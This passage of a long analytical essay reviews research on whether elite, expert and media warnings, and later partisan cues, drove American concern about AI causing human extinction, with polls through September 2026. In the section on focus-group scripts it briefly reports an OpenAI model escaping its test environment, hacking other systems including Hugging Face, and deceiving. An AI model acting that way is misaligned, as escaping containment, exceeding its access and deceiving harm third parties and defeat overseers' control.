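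These results are uncertain because nine years contain only 36 quarters, which is very little data for comparing so many causes. Several of the causes also changed together. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, when the parties were moving closer together and the economy was growing. Politicians might also have spoken about the climate more often because voters were already worried.

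In a footnote, Brulle and colleagues report that none of the causes had a statistically significant effect when they added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model. Researchers often add this term because opinion in one quarter tends to resemble opinion in the last. Brulle and colleagues argue that the term was inappropriate for their data and can hide real effects. They may be right, but the ranking of causes is less certain than the press coverage suggested.

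Adam Berinsky compared how casualties and party leaders influenced American support for wars from the Second World War to Iraq. According to Zaller's summary, Berinsky found that people responded mostly to what their leaders told them about events rather than to the events themselves.

If opinion about AI works the same way, ChatGPT's arrival would have alarmed few people until someone prominent said it was alarming. But anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT, whereas most Americans don't see a battlefield or live through a record-breaking hurricane. Brulle and colleagues say that people who live through extreme weather may well change their views, even though the national average doesn't move. So first-hand experience could affect opinion about chatbots more than it affected opinion about wars or the climate.

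### How news coverage sets the agenda

The media can also affect polls without passing on anyone's opinion. In a study published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential election. They also measured how much attention newspapers, magazines and television news gave each issue. The voters' ranking closely matched the media's. They called this the agenda-setting function of the media.

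A match like this doesn't show who influenced whom, since editors may cover the issues that already worry their readers. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested whether coverage changes opinion in a book of experiments published in 1987. They added stories about a particular problem, such as weak national defence, to television newscasts and showed them to volunteers over several days. The volunteers came to see that problem as more important. They also gave it more weight when they judged the president's performance, an effect that researchers call priming.

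Months of stories about AI could lead people to rank it higher among threats to humanity even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same. Agenda-setting of this kind should show up most clearly in questions like YouGov's British list of likely causes of extinction.

Agenda-setting is much harder to distinguish from elite cue-taking when polls ask about concern. In Zaller's model, people answer from whatever comes to mind, so heavy coverage can make them sound more worried just by keeping worrying ideas fresh. Someone who has recently seen mostly alarming stories about AI may tell a pollster they are concerned without trusting, or even remembering, whoever gave the warning.

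The effect of news coverage is also hard to separate from the effect of elites because so much coverage reports what elites say and do. The pause letter and Hinton's resignation were news because of who was involved. The number of news stories is therefore a poor measure of any independent effect of coverage, a problem Brulle and colleagues also faced in their work on climate change.

The effects of elite cues on public concern seem to fade. Brulle and colleagues, quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, describe the effects of communication on concern as "short lived". Concern was high only while media coverage was heavy and politicians were speaking about climate change, and it fell quickly once both declined.

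### Limits on elite influence

Twenty years after his book appeared, Zaller still thought the receive-accept-sample model was sound, but believed he had overstated its importance. Some opinions resist elite influence, and politicians often follow those opinions instead of trying to change them. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy privately told a journalist that America had no hope of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give it up to the communists and then win re-election. Polls at the time did not show such a strong commitment to Vietnam. Kennedy was responding to what he expected voters to think at the next election, which political scientists call latent opinion.

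If elites choose their positions partly by guessing what the public will want, then the public is influencing elites in some cases where it appears to be following them. This may have happened with the CAIS statement.

Abortion shows how firmly people can hold an opinion of their own. Zaller quotes research by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who used interviews with the same Americans in 1982 and 1997. People's views on abortion in the two years had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The correlation for party loyalty, which is unusually stable, was only slightly higher, at 0.63. Only nine of the 935 people had no opinion on abortion in 1982. When the parties took opposite sides on abortion, people who cared a lot about the issue were more likely to change their party than their view.

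Concern about AI extinction looks much less settled, since it varies with question wording and fell noticeably between 2023 and 2024. Elites are therefore likely to have more influence over it.

People also rely less on cues when they know something about the policy. Bullock's two experiments suggested this in 2011. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, ran two large experiments to test whether information or harder thinking reduces this reliance. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This is plausible because someone who thinks hard about an unfamiliar policy still knows little about it except who supports it.

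Many political scientists have suspected that party loyalty stops people from listening to the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested this in September 2021 on more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden (*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, 2023). Each person gave an opinion on 5 of 24 policy issues, on a seven-point scale. Before answering, they saw their own leader's position, a paragraph of arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither.

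Suppose, for example, that people who see neither the leader's position nor the opposing arguments average 5 on the scale. Seeing only the leader's position raises the average to 5.3, and seeing only the arguments lowers it to 4.6. If people weigh the two separately, those who see both should average 4.9, but if loyalty makes them ignore the arguments, their average should stay close to 5.3.

In the real data, people weighed the argument and their leader's position separately. Trump voters who read that torture rarely produces reliable intelligence became less supportive of waterboarding, and by a similar amount whether or not the researchers had told them that Trump favoured it. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reanalysed the data and got the same result.

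This is evidence against blind loyalty but not against cue-taking, since learning a leader's position did change people's answers. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) reports the researchers' interpretation that people treat a leader's position as useful information and weigh it with everything else they know. The researchers also warn that outside the experiment, leaders' positions usually come with supporting arguments from friendly media, which might make the positions harder to counter.

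*A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (Kertzer and Zeitzoff 2017) makes a stronger objection, citing a case in which the public divided although elites had not. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in July 2014, both parties in Washington supported Israel, and the Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas. On Zaller's model, attentive Democrats and Republicans should have moved together. But the paper reports a Gallup poll in which 65% of Republicans thought Israel's actions were justified, while Democrats thought them unjustified by 47% to 31%.

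Some Democrats may have been taking cues from commentators, activists or foreign leaders instead of their party's members of Congress. Kertzer and Zeitzoff prefer their own bottom-up explanation, which their experiments with cues from other citizens support. Concern about AI could therefore have risen without somebody famous starting it.

### Party cues and expert cues

Most of this research concerns politicians, but in 2023 the warnings about AI came mainly from scientists and company heads. People may respond differently to an expert's position than to a party's, because the expert's position shows them what a better-informed person believes rather than which side to take.

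Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, compared the effects of endorsements and information during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, before vaccines were available, they asked 14,946 Americans how likely they would be to get a safe and effective vaccine. Some respondents read that either President Trump or Anthony Fauci, the head of the government's infectious-disease institute, had endorsed it. Among those who read of no endorsement, about two-thirds said they were likely to get vaccinated.

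Trump's endorsement reduced the share of respondents who intended to get vaccinated by about 9 percentage points, making Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. Fauci's endorsement increased the share by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of just under 5, and had a similar effect on supporters of both parties. When respondents read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, the effects cancelled out.

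An expert can lose this advantage. When the researchers repeated the test in the spring of 2021, Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. By then Trump had begun to criticise him strongly, which may have made Fauci a partisan figure. But the second test included only people who were still unvaccinated, a smaller and more sceptical group, so the change may have little to do with Trump.

Even a passing mention of an expert body can affect a poll. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues asked whether mask rules should differ for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. For half the sample, they added "Following CDC recommendations", a reference to the government's public health agency, to one of the answers. This raised the share choosing that answer by 6 points, from about 24%, and the effect did not differ by party. In a similar test that September, when 68% already agreed with the agency, the gain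 was only 1.5 points.

YouGov's mention of the pause letter's signers in its poll of 3 April 2023 could have had an effect of similar size.

How much people trust someone depends on what they think that person knows and wants. *Armies and Influence* (Jost 2023) reports two experiments on foreign policy in which Americans deferred more to people with relevant experience. They deferred most to those who had served in widely trusted institutions, even when the institutions' work had little to do with the issue. This suggests that a famous scientist could influence opinion about AI without being an expert in it, as Stephen Hawking may have done in 2014.

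Elites have less influence when people suspect their motives. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three experiments that people followed their party much less when they read that lobbyists or donors were behind its position. The heads of AI companies have a financial interest in AI, so some people might dismiss their warnings as marketing. Others might find the warnings more convincing because they come from people who profit from the product.

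The type of government figure may also matter. In *Partisan polarization and resistance to elite messages*, Bhanot and Hopkins told some people that public health experts backed a pandemic policy and told others that government officials backed it. The experts' backing provoked no backlash, but the officials' backing reduced support among both parties. According to *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, party endorsements influence people more, and substantive information less, once the parties are far apart on an issue.

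### Signs of cue-taking in a series of polls

If the public takes its concern from elites, that concern should rise after widely covered warnings and fall when elites lose interest. Events that no prominent person interprets for the public should have less effect. A rise that lasts for years after the warnings stop would need another explanation.

Researchers could adapt the Danish comparison between different parties' voters to AI by comparing people who trust scientists or technology executives with people who don't, before and after a warning.

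Differences between people who follow the news closely and those who don't are harder to interpret. When elites mostly agree, the most attentive people should move towards them the most. Monmouth's 2023 poll fits this poorly, since people who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried than others. But moderately attentive people may move most if the message conflicts with their predispositions, and the least attentive may move most if coverage is very heavy. A researcher who counts all of these patterns as evidence of cue-taking can never be proved wrong, so it is important to decide in advance how widely the message spread and whether people had a reason to resist it.

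If party leaders take opposite sides on an issue, the gap between their supporters should be widest among those who follow politics closely. A gap has opened between liberals and conservatives on AI extinction, but it would be evidence of party cue-taking only if politicians had divided on the issue first.

The reasons people give can also help show whether they followed a cue or were persuaded by an argument. Someone persuaded by an argument should be able to repeat at least part of it, while someone who followed a cue may know only the conclusion and who supports it. Many people who agreed with the CAIS statement gave Rethink Priorities vague comments, which would fit cue-taking as well as they fit having had no earlier opinion.

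## Does hearing a warning about AI change people's minds?

If researchers choose at random who hears a warning, those who hear it and those who don't should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the warning. YouGov ran a small experiment like this in its second poll of April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter made news.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The shortest mentioned nobody's opinion. Another used the first poll's wording, which cited the technology leaders who had signed the letter. The longest cited the leaders and then critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research.

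| Whose views the question cited | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' | 61% | 19% |
| Technology leaders' and critics' | 60% | 20% |

Citing the leaders raised support by 4 points. With about 333 people per version, each figure for support has a margin of error of about 5.3 points, and the margin on the difference between 57% and 61% is:

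1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) ≈ 7.5 points

The true effect could be anything from a fall of 3 or 4 points to a rise of 11 or 12. The test was too small to support YouGov's conclusion that the wording seemed to matter little. In the pandemic experiments, a passing reference to the CDC moved answers by 6 points, and YouGov's test would probably have missed an effect of that size.

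Some respondents had also heard of the letter before YouGov mentioned it. Suppose half of all respondents had, and had already made up their minds. Reminding them would not change their answers, so a 4-point rise overall would mean an 8-point rise among the other half. The letter could therefore have had a larger effect outside the experiment than in it. And everyone had just answered questions about AI ending the human race, so even people who saw the shortest version had the danger in mind.

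The first poll, on 3 April, had found 69% support, and the same wording drew 61% a few days later. That drop is twice the size of the wording effect and too large to be due to chance. Support may have faded as the letter became old news, which would fit with people having followed its signers. But the two polls also differed in other ways.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory tested how real news coverage affects people's views on AI extinction risk. Otto (2023) summarises its first study in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. The 500 participants, Americans and Dutch people recruited through Prolific, were split into ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video about AI and extinction, and answered the same questions just before and just after. On average, participants' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human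 extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also listed three likely causes of extinction, and 40% either added AI to their list afterwards or moved it up.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven recent news items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item. It also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10, which it had not done before.

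| News item | Rise in average concern (0–10) | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | 1.5 | About 8 points |
| CNN, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 1.5 | 9 points |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 1.3 | 9 points |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down | 1.3 | 11 points |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 1.3 | About 4 points |
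| Fox News article on Hinton's view of extinction | 0.9 | About 4 points |
| Fox News video of the White House's response | 0.7 | About 8 points |

The Observatory thinks trust explains the differences. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. AI rose on the lists of 52% of those who read *The Economist*, but only about 30% of those who saw a Fox News item.

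With 50 people per item, though, the margin on the difference between 52% and 30% is about 19 points, and comparing the best of seven items with the worst exaggerates the difference. The estimates of extinction risk don't follow trust in the outlets either. The Fox video did as well as *The Economist*, while one of the two *Time* articles did as badly as the Fox article. The items also differed in content, so nobody can tell how much the outlet's name mattered. The Fox article on Hinton reported a famous scientist's explicit warning about extinction, yet it was among the least effective.

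Asking people the same questions twice within minutes has a more basic problem. Someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity can guess what the researchers hope to hear. Even an honest participant will still be thinking about AI when asked again for three causes of extinction, so naming it shows little more than that the video made AI salient for a few minutes. A comparison group that watched a video about, say, asteroids would have helped, but there wasn't one.

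Readers of Otto's post raised two further objections. Vasco Grilo pointed out that the study's count of people affected treated a fall in someone's estimate as no effect. People who carelessly gave a slightly higher number the second time would therefore inflate the count, with no offset from those who gave a lower one. The averages don't have this problem. Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's volunteers are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Biden over Trump.

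### Arguments, counterarguments and a dummy

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans over four rounds estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. The study included something like a placebo.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked ninth at raising their estimates of the risk, ahead of two arguments about actual danger.

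In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap as large as 100 people against 75 would still occur about 7% of the time. Some of the changes were certainly noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions than people who typed a number, presumably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place.

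In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, often while saying that they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised it. The researchers eventually blamed the counterarguments they had listed under each argument, and when they removed these, estimates went up overall. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance about one time in 80. However, different people took part in each round, and the researchers call the poll "small and scrappy".

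If counterarguments do have this effect, it matters a good deal for 2023, because newspapers that reported the pause letter or the CAIS statement often quoted someone who thought the danger was exaggerated. Their readers' situation was therefore closer to AI Impacts' first round than to its main one. YouGov's test suggests otherwise, since adding the critics lowered support for the pause by only one point. But YouGov gave the critics a single sentence and asked about a policy.

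The 1.3 points are also small compared with the Observatory's 6.8. Full articles and videos may persuade people more than a paragraph does, and the Observatory found that longer items tended to have more effect. The music result suggests another explanation, which is that people who have agreed to be shown an argument respond politely to whatever they are shown.

### Randomised tests of news coverage

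Before ChatGPT existed, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether a single sentence could change support for developing AI. Some people read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", others read that it could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and others read neither. Support was 55% after the warning, 59% after the hopeful sentence and 58% with no sentence. The researchers also showed some people pictures of menacing film robots, which made no difference. This is weak evidence against the theory that people get their worries about AI from films, since seeing one picture in a survey may not have the same effect as watching films for decades.

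A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication* used much longer texts to test framing, which means stressing some aspects of a subject over others. In May 2024, some of the 3,165 American respondents read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, while a control group read only a definition of AI. Respondents rated how positive AI's effects would be on a seven-point scale. The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the one on benefits left it unchanged.

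Bad news about AI persuaded people about twice as strongly as good news did. Some of this effect may come from who was left in the comparison. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group and only 829 and 877 in the two groups given articles. People who will read 400 words in a survey may be more interested in AI, or easier to persuade, than people who won't. The bad-news article was also about ordinary harms, which are easier to believe in than extinction.

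*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to testing what happened in 2023. Its three experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants in all, mostly Americans and some British. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

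Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, proportionally about half as large. That rise could easily have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing (they had registered 69 in advance). The control group saw no headlines, so part of the effect might come from reading anything about AI.

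They mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and found no consistent sign that it does. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even those who had just read five headlines about catastrophe. Coverage of extinction in 2023 could therefore have given people a new worry without reducing their existing ones.

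By 2024, participants had also lived through a year of such headlines, so the same experiment in February 2023 might have found a larger effect.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

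About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) gave the same answer both times, but 29 of the 35 who changed their answer raised it.

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number of people | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
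|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was far from representative of the public. People who spend an evening on a talk with that title are already interested in the subject, and 93% of them agreed with the CAIS statement before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that people may feel some pressure to report a higher number after an hour of hearing why it should be high, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the paper, which measures how persuasive his own talk was.

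The pattern by familiarity is what one would expect if people who know the arguments have already reacted to them. It supports the suspicion that experiments run after 2023 underestimate the effect of the first warnings.

But Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between people's familiarity with the arguments and their estimates before the talk. If hearing the arguments permanently added 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, people who had already heard a lot about them should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. The effect may wear off, or the people who came despite knowing little about the subject may have been unusually worried to begin with. Fifteen newcomers are too few to show which explanation is right, but the first would fit Monmouth's surveys, where people who had heard more about AI were no more worried.

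### Persuading people and getting them to act

A warning can convince people without making them do anything. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. On 20–21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

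Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They also report that very few people searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the CAIS statement.

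This method can only rank messages against each other. Even if all 18 had alarmed people, one theme would still have come last. The study also didn't measure anyone's opinion before and after. The result fits *The Argument*'s finding that few voters who expect extinction make AI a priority, but it is weak evidence on whether the warnings of 2023 raised concern.

Warnings about AI seem to work better when they make the danger concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about a risk from AI, such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Concern rose after every story, and it rose slightly more when the story was about one person than when it gave statistics. The most compelling story was about a fictional victim of a nerve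 agent designed by AI. Warning about extinction this way is harder because it has no victims yet.

### Who gives the warning

None of these results separates the effect of the warning from the effect of the person giving it. Real coverage changes both at once. In the Observatory's first study, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears did especially well, and one reader commenting on Otto's post credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with a documentary filmmaker, James Barrat.

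Two small studies compared an appeal to experts with other arguments, and neither found that it did better. In AI Impacts' survey, the argument from expert opinion came last of eleven. A reader suggested that this was because the argument said experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who had said 24% might reasonably lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%. If so, people were taking a cue from the experts, but the experts' estimate made them less worried, whereas the headline "experts warn of extinction" can make people more worried.

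In the other study, *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts and asked how it had changed their concern, on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). The text about experts' worries averaged 1.52 and the other three ranged from 1.24 to 1.88, but the differences could all be due to chance. People who read the text about experts finished the survey fastest, in about a minute and a half, compared with three or four minutes for the others. The study had no control group, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

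Wilson's study also shows that results depend heavily on how researchers ask. Asked whether the reading had made them more concerned, 79% of people said yes, but when AI Impacts asked for a number before and after, 20% gave a higher number the second time.

Cues from experts can increase support for AI, as messages about a scientific consensus did in two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). But who delivers a message may matter less than what it says. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it made hardly any difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist.

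The closest thing to a test of warnings from company heads comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script in the first round cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

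For the second round, Engagious, a consultancy, replaced the three company heads in the script with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw the catastrophic risks as scaremongering. Engagious calls the effect sizable. But it had also rewritten other parts of the script and hadn't assigned people to the rounds at random, so the comparison can't show how much the incident contributed or whether the company heads had made the first version less persuasive.

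A proper test would give people the same warning about extinction from a scientist, a company head, a politician from each party or nobody at all, as researchers did with Trump's and Fauci's endorsements of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) used a design close to this in China. In April 2026, 635 adults saw a mock social media post about one of two kinds of AI risk for 40 seconds. The post came from scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, a well-known science commentator or an AI. Participants then reported their fear of AI and how credible they found the post. Each of the twelve combinations of risk and source had only about 53 participants.

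None of these experiments shows Americans the same extinction warning attributed to different people. That test is still needed, and it would not be hard to run. A pollster needs about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions. YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023 had 20,810 respondents, enough for thirteen versions, and was conducted at the one time when many people had still not heard the warnings.

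### How large the effects are, and how long they last

The studies used different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale makes them roughly comparable.

| What people saw or heard | Compared with | Change, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Five headlines about extinction | People who saw none | 6–7% (five-point scale); 3% (ten-point scale) |
| Mock article on AI's everyday risks | People who read a definition | 13% |
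| Articles and videos on extinction, first study | Their own earlier answers | 7% |
| News items of April 2023 | Their own earlier answers | 7–15% |
| One short argument | Their own earlier answers | 1% |
| The Harvard event | Their own earlier answers | 6% |

These changes are modest, but even a small shift in an average can noticeably change a poll result. Suppose that answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, which is typical for such questions. A rise of 0.25 in the average would then move about 8 people in 100 across a dividing line near the middle of the scale, such as the one between "not very concerned" and "somewhat concerned". The largest changes over time in Monmouth's and YouGov's polls on extinction were 10 or 11 points. Warnings could plausibly produce swings of that size if nearly everyone heard them, but they probably couldn't produce the whole 46%.

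Experiments that pay people to read five headlines in a row differ from how people normally encounter warnings about AI. In the spring of 2023, many people saw no warning, or saw one and forgot it. Others saw dozens over several months, from people they admired, and heard friends discuss the warnings. No experiment has reproduced that, and the fortieth headline could have no effect or a larger one than the first.

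Hardly anything is known about how long the effects last. The researchers took their second measurement within minutes or, at Harvard, the same evening. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but neither of the Observatory's studies included a later follow-up. If half of the 6.8-point rise in the first study had persisted, people's estimates would have stayed about 3 points higher. Surveying the same participants again a month later would be cheap, and it would show whether a warning changes what people believe or only what they are thinking about when they answer.

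## Do party and trust in the speaker decide who worries?

In 2023, Americans on the left and right were about equally worried that AI might end the human race. YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Chance could easily produce gaps of 3 points in polls of this size. Rethink Priorities (2023) found in April that support for a pause in AI research did not vary by party, although support for regulating AI did.

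By September 2026, YouGov's figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Whether party cues caused that gap depends partly on when party leaders took sides.

### What party leaders said in 2023

Few party leaders talked about extinction in 2023, and those who did came from both parties, so voters had little to divide over. At the Senate hearing in May, Blumenthal, a Democrat, brought up Altman's old warning about humanity's survival, and Hawley, a Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In September the two senators proposed a licensing system for powerful AI models.

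At the end of October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London that people should also call some present harms existential, such as an older person losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Donald Trump, then out of office, played little part in the debate.

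Neither party therefore offered voters a clear line on extinction risk from AI. Party cues can't have caused much of the concern in 2023, which leaves scientists, company heads and the press as the elites the public might have followed.

### When the gap opened

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that fretting about safety would not win the contest over AI. If Republicans had simply followed their leaders' clear position, they should have become less worried than Democrats within a few months.

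There was no sign of this by August 2025. When YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. That comparison slightly understates Democrats' concern, because 56% of them used one of their three picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. But Republicans were also more likely to feel negative about AI in general (43% to 34%).

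Other surveys from 2025 found small gaps or none. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reported that 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to do the economy more harm than good. The website Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI, using data collected in October 2025, according to the longer report by Travis M. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern, and demographic traits together explained only 8% of the variation.

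Democrats had become the more negative party by early 2026. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 citizens in February and March, 48% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought AI had been bad for society. In the same survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 7 points after allowing for the weighting, so the gap is probably real.

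On AI specifically, though, the parties still hardly differed. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov asked its usual question about AI ending humanity, and 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. With 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans in the sample, the margin on the difference between the two parties is:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 362 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 309) ≈ 7.6 points

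The weighting increases this to nearly 10 points, so the poll could have missed a moderate gap. But much of the 4-point difference came from Republicans being more likely to say they were not sure. Among people who took a side, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned.

The gap on extinction therefore seems to have opened mainly between April and September 2026, well over a year after Trump took his position. The date is approximate because the April figures are by party and the September ones by ideology. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so the gap between liberals and conservatives is usually wider than the one between Democrats and Republicans.

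### The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies went further than they had in the CAIS statement. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slowing the development of advanced AI. Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk and still described AI as an economic and technological priority.

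The Democratic position was less clear. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had warned in late 2025 that people might lose control of AI. But The Express Tribune describes politicians of both parties in Washington as debating how to balance the need for safeguards against the need to compete with China, which does not amount to a warning.

The same article covers a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for *Politico* on 13–15 September. Of the respondents, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among 2024 voters, 70% of those who chose Harris and 60% of those who chose Trump saw at least a moderate risk. If each group had about 700 people, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is roughly 5 points.

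It is hard to know what people meant by a "moderate" risk. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that moderate, or even significant. Public First had asked for a probability in March 2023, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much opinion changed.

The widest gap came a few days later. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The question covered every kind of risk, including job losses and deepfakes, and the 29% excludes Republicans who thought the risks were real but less severe.

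| Poll | What people answered | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| The Hill, July 2023 | Concerned about AI as a threat to human existence | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is a likely cause of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
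| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 52% | 48% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

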